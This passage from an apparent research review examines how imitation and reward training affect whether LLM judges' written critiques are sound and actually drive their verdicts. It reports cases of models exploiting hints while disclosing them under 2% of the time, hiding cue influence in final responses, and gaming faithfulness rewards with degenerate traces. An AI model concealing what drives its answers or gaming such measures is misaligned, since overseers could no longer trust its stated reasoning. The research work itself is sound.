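In Wang and colleagues' combined reward, the part for reasons also depends on their order. It uses average precision, a measure from search engines:

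AP = (sum of P(k) over every position k that holds a matching reason) / number of human reasons

P(k) is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match a human one. Suppose there are two human reasons, and the judge matches them with its first and third. P(1) is 1 and P(3) is 2/3, so AP is (1 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.83. If the matches come second and third instead, AP falls to 0.58. The judge therefore earns more by putting the important reasons first. The full reward is

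reward = AP × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

The earlier group of eight outputs on the summaries shows the effect. Six picked A, of which four counted the words, one invented a fault in B, and one praised A's style. With a reward for verdicts alone, all six got an advantage of +0.58. With the combined reward, the four that counted the words get 0.5 each, because they match one of the two human reasons and put it first. The other four outputs get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, so the advantage is +1 for the four that counted the words and −1 for the other four.

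One of the two outputs that picked B had also counted the words correctly, but if the outputs are equally long, the correct count now has a total weight of 4 − 1 = 3 in the update, and the invented fault has −1. Under the verdict-only reward, each had a weight of 0.58. Lai and colleagues' pass-or-fail reward gives the same advantages here.

Both rewards give a right verdict with no matching reason the same score as a wrong verdict. A judge that gives a valid reason missing from the reference therefore loses marks in testing, and training makes it less likely to give that reason. RM-NLHF uses a milder rule. Its judge gets 1 for a right verdict plus a bonus for a critique that resembles the human one, so a right verdict always scores higher than a wrong one.

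The combined rewards clearly improve the scores they are designed to improve. In Lai and colleagues' test, spurious correctness fell below its starting level at both sizes and on all three sets. In Wang and colleagues' test, RC rose by 0.121 on HelpSteer3, where the judge had learned from the training data what kinds of reasons to give. It rose by only 0.014 on creative writing, where the combined reward mainly prevented the decline that came with verdict-only training. One-sided praise also nearly disappeared, but this is less impressive because the items in the reward were all faults.

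The evidence conflicts on whether the combined reward improves accuracy. On the hard pairs in JudgeBench, Wang and colleagues' 14B judge scored 79.1% with the combined reward and 70.0% with the verdict-only reward. *EnGRICH* later trained judges with both rewards and found no overall gain from the combined one. Across seven tests, a 4B judge averaged 65.9% with either reward, and a 12B judge averaged 66.6% with the combined reward and 67.4% with the verdict-only reward. The comparison was uneven, however, because the combined reward needs human reasons, which only 12,000 pairs had, while the verdict-only judges trained on all 60,000.

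*EnGRICH* gives firmer evidence about the quality of critiques. Its method also rewards critiques, using checklists that a second model writes. When the researchers removed only that reward, the share of correct verdicts with poorly matching critiques rose from 17% to 26%.

Rewarding a judge only for its reasons does not work. When Wang and colleagues tried it, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. This is the reverse of the problem with verdict-only training, because here the reward does not constrain the verdict. The paper gives no figures for this run, but the result shows that a judge can list the right reasons without basing its verdict on them.

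The RM-NLHF paper tests a less extreme version, in which the judge could earn the bonus for its critique even when its verdict was wrong. It reports that average accuracy over seven tests fell from 64.8% to 62.8%, but the seven scores behind the first figure average 63.4%, so the real drop is about 0.6 points. Later in training, the judge's critiques also stopped becoming more similar to human ones, or became less similar, so rewarding critiques regardless of the verdict did not improve them.

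### Do the scores measure soundness?

Matching a reference is only indirect evidence that a critique is sound. A sound critique can fail the test, as above, and Sun and colleagues point out that a critique can also resemble the reference while making unsupported claims. Lai and colleagues accept that several lines of reasoning may justify the same preference, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models rarely fail their test. For example, GPT-5's spurious correctness is between 3% and 12% when it reasons before answering. Lai and colleagues conclude that good preference data usually has a fairly objective rationale, which capable models find.

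Some of this agreement is circular, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and graded the critiques, and was also one of the models tested. On PPE, it agreed with the recorded preference on only 62.7% of pairs, but on those pairs it failed only 1.6% of its own critiques. GPT-5's low failure rate is better evidence, because a different company built that model. But the best models in Wang and colleagues' test covered only about 40% of the human reasons. That test is stricter, since it requires every reason and not just the decisive one, but strong models may also agree with each other more than with people.

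The label-conditioned references have a further weakness. Under the prompt, Gemini had to explain how minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting justify the label if it found no material difference between the answers. For those pairs, the reference is a post-hoc critique, and a judge that picks the same answer for a more substantial reason can fail because it didn't mention the formatting.

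Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's grading with human grading on 53 critiques and found close agreement (an F1 of 0.90). But the human graders, like Gemini, compared each critique with Gemini's reference, so the comparison checks the grading but not the references.

Human reference critiques make flawed critiques easier to detect. The RM-NLHF paper labels 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and tests several automatic graders on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 73% of the critiques when it assessed them directly, and about 92% when it compared their main arguments with those of human critiques. GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking a model whether a critique is correct is a poor substitute for comparing the critique with a reference.

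Sun and colleagues' checks need no references and can catch a false claim in a critique that reaches the right verdict. In one example, a question asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 trillion metres. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours, while Answer B makes a conversion error and gives about five minutes. Two critiques pick A, but one identifies the error, while the other calls B's five minutes "factually correct" and prefers A mostly for its presentation. On the check of whether the claims hold up, the first scores 0.94 and the second 0.23. In a wider test, the researchers replaced the evidence in critiques with invented details, and the overall score dropped in about 90% of cases. It also dropped in 17 to 21% of cases when they added only true and harmless remarks.

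These checks and the human references seem to have something in common. Sun and colleagues trained a judge to prefer critiques that do well on their checks, without using human reasons, and its score on Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3 test still rose from 0.206 to 0.262. That rise would be surprising if the score only measured whether a judge chooses the same valid reasons as the annotators.

Missing reasons also affect the level of the scores more than the comparison between judges, since every version of a judge faces the same references. They could explain the 14B judge's decline only if verdict-only training pushed it towards good reasons that the references leave out. The flaws that increased in Wang and colleagues' experiment suggest otherwise. One was making claims that nobody could check against the two answers, which is a fault whatever the reference contains. There is therefore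 fairly good evidence that verdict-only reward can make critiques less sound, though the 8B results show that it doesn't always do so.

### What about causal reliance?

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lai and colleagues altered a critique to see whether the verdict changed. Their results fit at least three explanations of what happened inside the judges rewarded only for their verdicts.

The judge's verdicts may no longer depend on the detailed reasons it used to write. Wang and colleagues' two versions earned almost the same reward for their verdicts during training, although one gave much vaguer reasons. If the lost detail had been essential to those verdicts, the vaguer judge should have earned less. But it scored lower on JudgeBench, which suggests that the detail may still matter on hard pairs.

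Alternatively, the judge may still have checked the answers but stopped reporting the checks. Wang and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to think carefully, and the judge could write up to 12,000 tokens, but RC covers only the final list of reasons. A judge could count the words of both summaries in its reasoning trace and then list only "A is easier to follow". The list would be a poor account of the decision, even though the verdict would still depend on the reasoning trace.

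The judge may also have come to rely on the superficial reasons it gives. Suppose it learns that the more detailed answer usually wins, picks B for that reason and writes "B is more detailed". Its RC would be low and its reason poor, but the critique would disclose what influenced the verdict, and altering that sentence might well change the verdict. Such a judge would be more faithful than one that picks B for its detail but lists the reasons a human expert would give.

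Sun and colleagues come closer to a causal test, but of the link between the answers and the critique. They slightly edited one of the two answers to change an important point, then checked whether the critique changed to match. For a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B, training on the quality of critiques raised the share that changed to match from 64.5% to 88.9%. But like the earlier test with altered criminal cases, this one changed the model's input rather than its critique, so it doesn't measure whether the verdict causally relies on the critique.

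## Which training makes an answer depend more on the written reasoning?

Several groups have directly measured how much answers depend on the written reasoning, by cutting or altering that reasoning in models with different training. But those models were answering exam questions and solving puzzles, not judging.

The results apply to a judge only if it writes its reasons before its verdict and the pairs of answers it compares are about as hard to judge at a glance as these questions were to answer. A model that can answer immediately depends little on its reasoning. The training labels also matter, because a recorded preference may reflect a bias, unlike the single correct answer to a puzzle. A judge that writes long traces about mathematics or code comes close to meeting these conditions, but Prometheus, which writes short critiques of chat answers, falls much further short.

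### How often reasoning changes the first answer

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested eight models. Three were ordinary chat models trained on example conversations and human feedback. Two, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. The other three had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The multiple-choice questions covered common sense, short mystery stories, the entrance exam for American law schools and graduate-level science. The researchers used the cutting test described earlier, and also asked each model for an answer before it reasoned.

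The distilled models' final answer differed from their first in 65% of cases on average, compared with 25% for the chat models and 24% for the models trained with reinforcement learning. At face value, training a model to copy a reasoning model's traces makes its answers depend much more on the written reasoning than reinforcement learning does.

But the distilled models' first answers were often no better than guesses. The table gives accuracy before and after reasoning for three models built on Qwen2.5 32B.

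| Questions | Chat model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | Reinforcement learning (QwQ-32B) | Distilled (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 87% → 86% | 84% → 87% | 19% → 86% |
| Law school exam, reading | 87% → 82% | 85% → 90% | 86% → 86% |
| Law school exam, logic puzzles | 34% → 36% | 40% → 93% | 37% → 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 36% → 47% | 40% → 64% | 38% → 61% |

The common-sense questions have five options, so 19% is about what guessing would give. The chat model got 87% of them right when answering immediately, so the distilled model probably had the knowledge too. Its training texts always put a long trace before the answer, so it may have become bad at answering without one. If so, its answer depends on having written something first, but not necessarily on what it wrote.

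The questions seem to matter as much as the training. The distilled model could answer the reading questions without reasoning, and reasoning did not improve its accuracy on them. None of the three models could solve the logic puzzles without reasoning. Reasoning raised QwQ's accuracy on those puzzles by 53 percentage points, so it must have changed at least 53% of QwQ's answers.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured how undecided each model was before reasoning, on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (evenly split between the options). On the common-sense questions, the distilled models averaged 0.59, the chat models 0.14 and the models trained with reinforcement learning 0.13. A model that starts undecided can easily change its answer, so the 65% may reflect initial uncertainty more than a habit of correcting mistakes. Initial uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because on one set of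 yes/no questions the models trained with reinforcement learning were the least certain, at 0.72 against 0.46 for the distilled ones. Another possible cause, according to the researchers, is that the distilled models had no later training on human feedback, so they weren't trained to write reasoning that people like to read.

In the distilled models, the probability of the final answer often jumped near the end of the trace, frequently at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needed the entire trace. But the last step might have stated the answer and the model copied it, as a judge can copy a score from the closing sentence of its critique. A test that cuts the trace short can't distinguish between these two explanations.

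The mismatches between reliance and disclosure described earlier also differed by training. In the two smaller distilled models, the answer suggested by a misleading cue often became more likely during reasoning that never mentioned the cue, as with critique 4. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, the suggested answer was usually likely from the start and stayed likely, even when the trace credited the cue.

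### Two measures of written reasoning

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared finished models whose training differed in many ways. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained their own models and measured the models' reasoning before, during and after training.

Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is a finer version of the cutting test. Let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer when the reasoning stops after k tokens, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

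CIR = average over k = 1 … T of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With logarithms to base 2, JS is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

In this example, a judge assesses the two summaries with the 50-word limit and picks A. An experimenter cuts the critique at only four points, to keep the arithmetic short. The table gives the probability of verdict A at each point.

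| Critique so far | Judge that relies on its count | Judge that had already settled on A |
|---|---|---|
| "A has 46 words" | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "… and keeps to the limit." | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "… B has 70" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "… and breaks it." | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| CIR | 0.07 | 0 |

JS(0.5, 0.9) is 0.147, so the first judge scores (0.147 + 0.147 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.07. This is low, even though the verdict depends entirely on the count, because a judge choosing between two answers has a 50% chance of being right before it writes anything. In a puzzle with thousands of possible answers, the starting probability is close to 0, and the same jump to 0.9 halfway through gives a CIR of 0.38. A judge that starts evenly split and never leans towards the other answer can't score above 0.31, however much it relies on its critique. We therefore can't predict a judge's CIR from scores on puzzles, although they might still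 help us predict whether it will rise or fall during training.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning alone points to one answer. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it.

SR = 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times, otherwise 0

Yu and colleagues call this measure permissive because reasoning can pass with steps missing. It would be even more permissive for judges. The critique "A is plain and easy to follow" would probably pass because it clearly points to A, even though it leaves out the word limit. SR would then show only that the critique supports the verdict, which is also true of a post-hoc critique.

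### Reward for the right answer only

Yu and colleagues used GRPO, with a reward based on the final answer, to train Qwen2.5 3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, including small sudokus, matrix operations and geometry. CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the reasoning hardly affected the answer.

In one extreme case, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt. It behaved much like the judge imagined earlier, which replaces its critiques with stock phrases and loses no reward.

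To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer without reasoning. The models that reasoned were on average 5 points less accurate than this second set on tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. This fits the shortcut argument, that a model stops using its reasoning when it can find the answer without it.

In the same study, reward clearly strengthened the reasoning on the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. On the puzzles, CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Outcome training might therefore make a judge of mathematical proofs rely more on its critiques, and a judge trained on easy chat pairs rely on them less.

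Misleading information in the prompt gives the model another shortcut. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), models solved arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer, which was correct 75% of the time during training. With an ordinary reward for the right answer, accuracy levelled off near 75%, about what a model would get by always following the suggestion. When the experimenters changed the suggestion, the model's answers increasingly followed it instead of the written working. Judges are in a similar situation if the answer recorded as preferred is usually the longer one or the one with an expert's name.

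The reasoning can also come to disagree with the answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images. During reinforcement learning, the share of responses whose reasoning was both correct and consistent with the final answer often fell, even without misleading captions. A growing mismatch would be hard to explain if the models derived their answers from their reasoning, though this share does not measure whether the reasoning causes the answer.

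### A few expert traces before the reward

Yu and colleagues then tried imitation as a remedy. For eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero, they used o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, to write step-by-step solutions. They trained the 3B model to reproduce between 2 and 512 of these solutions, then applied the same reinforcement learning as before. The table gives approximate final scores.

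| Expert traces copied first | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without expert traces to 50–63% with the larger sets. Every version had the same base model, tasks and reward, so this comparison is better evidence for the effect of imitation than the one by Lewis-Lim and colleagues. It suggests that a small amount of imitation can stop training on reward from making the reasoning irrelevant to the answer, at least on tasks where a small model can't reason well by itself.

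A likely explanation is that reward can only reinforce reasoning that the model already writes sometimes. On the 40 puzzles, tasks with a higher CIR before training tended to have a higher CIR afterwards (rank correlation 0.40). Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, found a similar pattern in the style of reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on 920 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to competition problems and compared it with three models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model often wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark a doubt or a change of approach. The base model rarely used them, and reinforcement learning hardly made them more common. The distilled model solved 61% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 51% for the best of the other three.

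Words that express doubt don't prove that the reasoning matters. When Hu and colleagues prevented the distilled model from writing them, its accuracy fell but stayed comparable, and it expressed doubt in other ways. The experiment didn't cut or alter the content of the reasoning.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also supports copying traces first. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning traces raised the paper's measure of faithful reasoning, and the model then learned better from few examples. Fine-tuning on the same kind of data without the reasoning did not have this benefit.

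This evidence doesn't support the recipe for Prometheus, because the training differed. Yu and colleagues trained the student on o3-mini's reasoning but left out the separate final answer. This removes the last term, −log p(v | x, c), from the fine-tuning loss described earlier, so the student didn't practice giving an answer after another model's reasoning. It learned to give answers during reinforcement learning, from its own traces. Prometheus was trained on the critique and the score together, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Also, o3-mini had to solve the puzzle, while GPT-4, Prometheus's teacher, was given the score and had to justify it.

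It's hard to know which of these differences matters most, because the experiment compared expert traces with no traces, not with traces that included the answer. The closest match among judges is a student that copies a reasoning model's own working and then trains on rewards. The RM-R1 traces that o3 rewrote to reach a given verdict fit less well than traces written without knowledge of the verdict.

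### Rewarding the dependence itself

A developer can also reward the property directly. Yu and colleagues added either measure to the usual reward for the right answer, without any expert traces:

reward = score for the answer + α × SR

or

reward = score for the answer + β × CIR

With α and β set to 1, rewarding either CIR or SR raised both and left accuracy about the same. A model could raise SR just by repeating the question in its reasoning, but SR still improved when measured on traces with any paraphrase of the question removed.

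*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the Yu and colleagues who introduced CIR, reports much worse results from rewarding it. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. With the CIR reward, the average trace shrank to 316 tokens, and only 30% of traces explicitly derived the answer. With the usual reward, the average trace was 1,890 tokens, and accuracy on the new puzzles was 41.8%, compared with 34.2% for the CIR reward.

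The CRoS paper explains this as gaming the measure. If the reasoning contains little useful information, the final answer is partly a guess, and cutting the text at any point is likely to change it. CIR then rises even though the reasoning has become worse. The paper also tests a reward for sensitivity to inserted errors. As a side effect, models trained with it corrected themselves less often, which makes an inserted error more likely to reach the final answer.

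As an alternative, the CRoS method shuffles the reasoning steps and leaves their wording unchanged. Let ℓ(s) be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after reasoning s, and let s₁ and s₂ be two shuffled versions. The score is

F = ℓ(s) − [ℓ(s₁) + ℓ(s₂)] / 2

Within a GRPO group, correct outputs with higher F get more reward. Models trained this way kept writing long traces (1,762 tokens on average) and reached 46.8% on the new puzzles.

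F has two weaknesses as a measure of causal reliance. First, the method computes F with a frozen copy of the model from before training, so it measures whether the text would guide that earlier model, not whether the trained model uses it. Second, F rewards reasoning whose order matters, as in a proof. A judge's critique may instead list five independent faults that could each affect the verdict, whatever their order. Shuffling them would barely change the verdict's probability, so the critique would score poorly.

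The two groups' results with CIR conflict, and their models, puzzles and ways of adding the reward all differ. But CIR clearly becomes less trustworthy as a measure once training has rewarded it. A judge trained to score well on a test that cuts its written reasoning would need a different test afterwards.

### Which models disclose a cue?

The evidence for reinforcement learning is stronger on disclosure. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option D. As in the cue tests described earlier, they looked at cases where the answer switched and counted only explicit admissions of the cue's influence.

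DeepSeek-R1's responses cited the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base. The rates for reasoning models from the Qwen and Gemini families were 47% and 68%, while no chat model exceeded 13%. The rates depended heavily on the cue. When a black square marked the correct answers in the examples and then a possibly wrong option in the question, DeepSeek-R1's responses cited the square's influence 25% of the time. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", no model's responses cited it as the reason for a changed answer in more than a few percent of cases.

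Chua and Evans suggest that a reward for right answers may encourage a model to write down every factor it should weigh, including the professor's opinion. They also suspect that chat models learn to hide such factors because reward models, which score responses for quality, give lower scores to responses that admit them. To test this, they had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer but differed in whether they admitted the cue's influence. Excluding ties, GPT-4o rated the response without the admission higher in 63 to 71% of cases. This evidence is indirect, since GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that developers used. Still, it suggests that training a judge to write critiques that another model rates highly could teach the judge to hide what influenced its verdict.

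The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 doesn't isolate the effect of reward. Reasoning models wrote traces two to five times as long, which gave them more chances to mention a cue, although they still scored higher when Chua and Evans also counted false admissions. Imitating another model's traces can produce much of the same benefit. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces admitted the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the original chat model almost never did. The trained model admitted the black square's influence only 9% of the time.

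The disclosure rates from Lewis-Lim and colleagues, which the table averages over two sets of questions, show a similar split. The metadata cue was a tag in the prompt that looked hidden and contained an answer.

| Models | Professor cue | Metadata cue |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, 7B to 32B | 4% | under 1% |
| Reinforcement learning, 32B | 41% | 54% |
| Distilled, 32B | 38% | 29% |
| Distilled, 7B and 8B | 43% | 2% |

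The distilled models disclosed the professor's influence as often as the models trained with reinforcement learning did, but the distilled models, especially the smaller ones, disclosed the metadata's influence less often. A student can therefore inherit a teacher's tendency to disclose as well as its omissions, but that tendency may not extend to every cue. If a distilled judge disclosed that an expert's name influenced its verdict, that would be weak evidence that it also discloses the influence of answer order.

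### Does reward itself increase disclosure?

Tracking one model through training gives a better answer than comparing finished models. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and found, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), that reinforcement learning on outcomes increased disclosure only modestly before it levelled off. Their finished models also disclosed less than one would expect from Chua and Evans's figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

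Their most worrying result came from training that rewarded models for following a hint. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. An outcome-trained judge could do the same if the preferences it is trained on favour answers with an expert's name attached.

The CRoS paper gives a more recent before-and-after comparison on a small model. Gemma 3 4B acknowledged influential hints 20.2% of the time before training and 18.8% after training with the usual reward, which therefore made little difference. The rate fell to 10.7% with the CIR reward and 13.3% with the SR reward. The shuffling reward raised it to 34.0%, but also made the model follow misleading hints more often (21.8% of the time, against 13.9% with the usual reward). Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that hints influenced the answer without acknowledgement about 14% of the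 time with the shuffling reward and 11% with the usual one, so unacknowledged influence may have been more common even though the model acknowledged hints more often.

Young tested 12 newer open models on 498 questions with six types of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen, Benton and colleagues, but Young's hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and Young's grader probably used a broader definition of disclosure. Changing the grader moved the overall rate on the same responses from 69.7% to 82.6%. Small differences in disclosure rates between studies therefore mean very little.

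All 12 models had gone through reinforcement learning, some after fine-tuning on examples, so the study can't compare reinforcement learning with imitation. It does show a large gap between what models disclose in their reasoning and in their final responses. In a rough keyword count, they mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final responses. For gpt-oss-120b, the teacher of the Qwen3 judges described earlier, the figures were 93% and 0%. Part of this gap may be because a multiple-choice question invites a very short final response. But if a judge reasons in a trace and then writes a separate critique for the user, the trace could disclose a bias that the critique omits, and the training data of a student that copies only the critiques would not include that disclosure.

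### The missing test on judges

No published study seems to have run these tests on a distilled judge and an outcome-trained judge with the same base model. The closest work on judges varies something other than the training. Tapwal and colleagues changed the prompts of general models. Mukherjee and Sitaram changed the verdicts of 41 judges by editing their internal activations, but those edits don't show what role a written critique played.

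Existing judges would allow a partial test. M-Prometheus and JudgeLRM both have versions built on Qwen2.5 7B, and both write their reasons before their scores. An experimenter could cut their critiques of the same answer pairs at several points, measure the probability of the final verdict at each cut, and then repeat the test with an expert's name attached to the worse answer. Model size should stay fixed because *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their reasoning steps more, independent of post-training.

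These two judges trained on different data, so a cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same pairs, one to imitate a teacher's traces and the other with rewards for its verdicts. It would also need to measure how undecided each judge is before it writes anything. Otherwise, a distilled judge might look as if it relied on its critique simply because it had become worse at giving a verdict without one.

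## What do recipes that combine imitation and reward achieve?

Developers train many newer judges with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so a comparison of the pure methods would leave these judges out. Imitation usually comes first and teaches the judge a format, a set of criteria and a way of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge's own outputs when they end in the right verdict. The puzzle experiments with expert traces suggest that this order can also keep the reasoning relevant to the answer, but those experiments did not test judges.

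### One speech judge, three methods

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *SPEECHCRITIC*, trained one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, by imitation, by reward and by a method in between. Their judge receives an English recording and two Japanese versions of it. It compares the versions on five points (the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults), with ties allowed on each, and then picks an overall winner. For each point, it must describe something a listener could hear, such as a misplaced pause.

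Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the training critiques and verdicts. Without help, it called a tie on 19.8% of the individual points, compared with 55.1% for people. Huo and colleagues therefore used about 300 human-labelled comparisons to turn acoustic measurements into hints, each giving the probability that people would choose A, B or a tie. The hints raised Gemini's F1 on the individual points from 42.3 to 48.5 but made no detectable difference to its overall verdicts. Gemini then labelled more than 10,000 comparisons.

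The first method was ordinary fine-tuning on this fixed text. The second, on-policy distillation, deals with exposure bias. The student writes its own critique and verdict, and a teacher reads them and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training reduces

L = average over all tokens of JS(student's probabilities, teacher's probabilities)

where JS is the divergence used in the CIR measure, here taken over the whole vocabulary. The teacher also received notes on each comparison, drawn from the training labels, which the student never saw.

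The third method applied reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned judge, rewarding its verdicts but not the text of its critiques. The main reward was 1 for a right overall verdict and −1 for a wrong one. If the overall verdict was right, the judge's verdicts on individual points could add or subtract up to 0.3, counting only the points where the reference had a winner.

| Training | Overall verdict right | F1 on the five points |
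|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 28.8 |
| Fine-tuning on Gemini's text | 69.5% | 52.4 |
| On-policy distillation from a fine-tuned 7B teacher | 71.7% | 52.2 |
| On-policy distillation from Qwen3-Omni 30B | 73.8% | 44.6 |
| The same, but the teacher has no notes | 56.8% | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 47.6 |
| On-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning | 73.9% | 52.9 |

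The untrained model did so badly mainly because it called an overall tie on 78% of the comparisons, which the rules forbid. So fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, partly because it teaches the judge what form a verdict takes. The differences among the better methods are small. The test has 290 comparisons, so one percentage point is about three of them.

The students took on their teachers' strengths and weaknesses. Qwen3-Omni without notes was right on 57.2% of the comparisons, and its student on 56.8%. When the same teacher had notes, its student gave good overall verdicts but had a much lower F1 on the individual points than the fine-tuned teacher's student. Whether the student started out untrained, fine-tuned or already trained with rewards changed its overall accuracy by less than two percentage points.

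Reinforcement learning mainly improved what it rewarded. Nearly all of the gain came from comparisons on which the human listeners agreed, where accuracy rose from 81.8% to 85.7%. The F1 on the individual points fell, probably because ties earned no reward and the judge's use of ties drifted. Rewarding only the overall verdict brought no gain.

### Did the speech judge's critiques improve?

Huo and colleagues had Japanese speakers listen to the recordings and compare critiques from the fine-tuned judge with critiques from the same judge after reinforcement learning. Both critiques in each pair supported the same overall verdict. The listeners found the evidence from the judge with reinforcement learning more accurate and specific in 11 of 28 judgments, preferred the fine-tuned judge's evidence in one, and saw no real difference in 16.

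This conflicts with the results of Wang, Liu and colleagues and of Lai and colleagues, in which rewarding verdicts alone often made critiques worse. The speech judge's reward also covered individual points, and its prompt required an audible observation for each. Either could explain the difference, but the listeners were also unreliable. When they saw the same pair of critiques again, they gave the same overall preference only 27% of the time, and their agreement on the separate criteria was between 41% and 64%.

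The listening test is weak evidence about soundness, because listeners could also prefer a critique for its detail. They favoured the evidence in critiques from Qwen3-Omni's student over that from the fine-tuned teacher's student by 13 to 2. But the critiques from Qwen3-Omni's student were about 50% longer, and their advantage appeared mainly where at least one of the verdicts was wrong.

The project did not test causal reliance, but one side experiment is relevant to it. A judge fine-tuned on verdicts alone got 70.7% of the overall verdicts right, the same as a judge fine-tuned on both verdicts and critiques. Each figure comes from a single run, but the result resembles the earlier ones for the Prometheus data.

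On-policy distillation could strengthen or weaken causal reliance, depending on the teacher. Suppose the student judges the two summaries from the earlier example, miscounts, writes that A has 64 words, and gives B a probability of 0.8. A teacher that follows the text so far might give B 0.9, which would train the student to rely more on its critique. If the teacher's notes favor A, however, it might give A 0.95, and the student would learn to pick A despite its critique. Its verdicts would then improve but depend less on the critique. This could have happened with the speech judge, because its teachers' notes came from Gemini's labels, but nobody has checked.

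### Two versions of RM-R1

Only some versions of RM-R1 were trained to imitate judging traces before reinforcement learning, which allows another comparison. Lai and colleagues tested two versions with 32 billion parameters. The lower rows show spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose critique misses the decisive reason.

| | Built on general Qwen2.5 | Built on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
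|---|---|---|
| Judging traces copied first | about 8,700 | none |
| Pairs for reinforcement learning | 64,000 | about 72,000 |
| Right verdicts on HelpSteer3 | 75.1% | 73.2% |
| Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | 32.9% | 50.7% |
| Spurious correctness, RewardBench 2 | 18.3% | 25.0% |
| Spurious correctness, PPE | 30.0% | 46.5% |

The two judges' verdicts on HelpSteer3 are almost equally accurate, but the second judge gives the wrong reasons for half of its correct verdicts, while the first does so for a third. The copied judging traces may well have contributed to this difference, since Claude and o3 wrote them and strong models tend to name the decisive reason.

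But the two judges also had different starting models and prompts. Chen, Li and colleagues told the first judge to write weighted criteria for chat requests and to quote or summarise both answers, while the second judge's prompt asked only for an evaluation and a verdict. A judge that must go through a list of criteria has more chances to mention the decisive one. RRM, which also started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had even higher spurious correctness, so the starting model may be the cause. Neither paper measured the critiques before reinforcement learning or tested causal reliance.

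Chen, Li and colleagues give one example that compares judges built from the same starting model. A user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A 14B judge trained by reinforcement learning, without first imitating traces, praised Answer A as comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1, which had imitated traces first, gave accuracy the most weight and chose B because A listed skin lesions and vision loss, which it said are not typical of the disease. RM-R1's critique is more substantial but partly unsound, because vision problems are a recognised complication.

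It is clearer how much each stage contributes to accuracy. Averaged over three test sets, the 32B judge scored 79.2 after copying traces and 81.2 once reinforcement learning was added. When the researchers replaced the reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on bare verdicts, the judge scored 77.8, lower than after copying alone. Copying also made the reinforcement learning steadier. When a 14B judge skipped the copying stage, its reward dropped sharply towards the end of training.

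### Between imitation and reward

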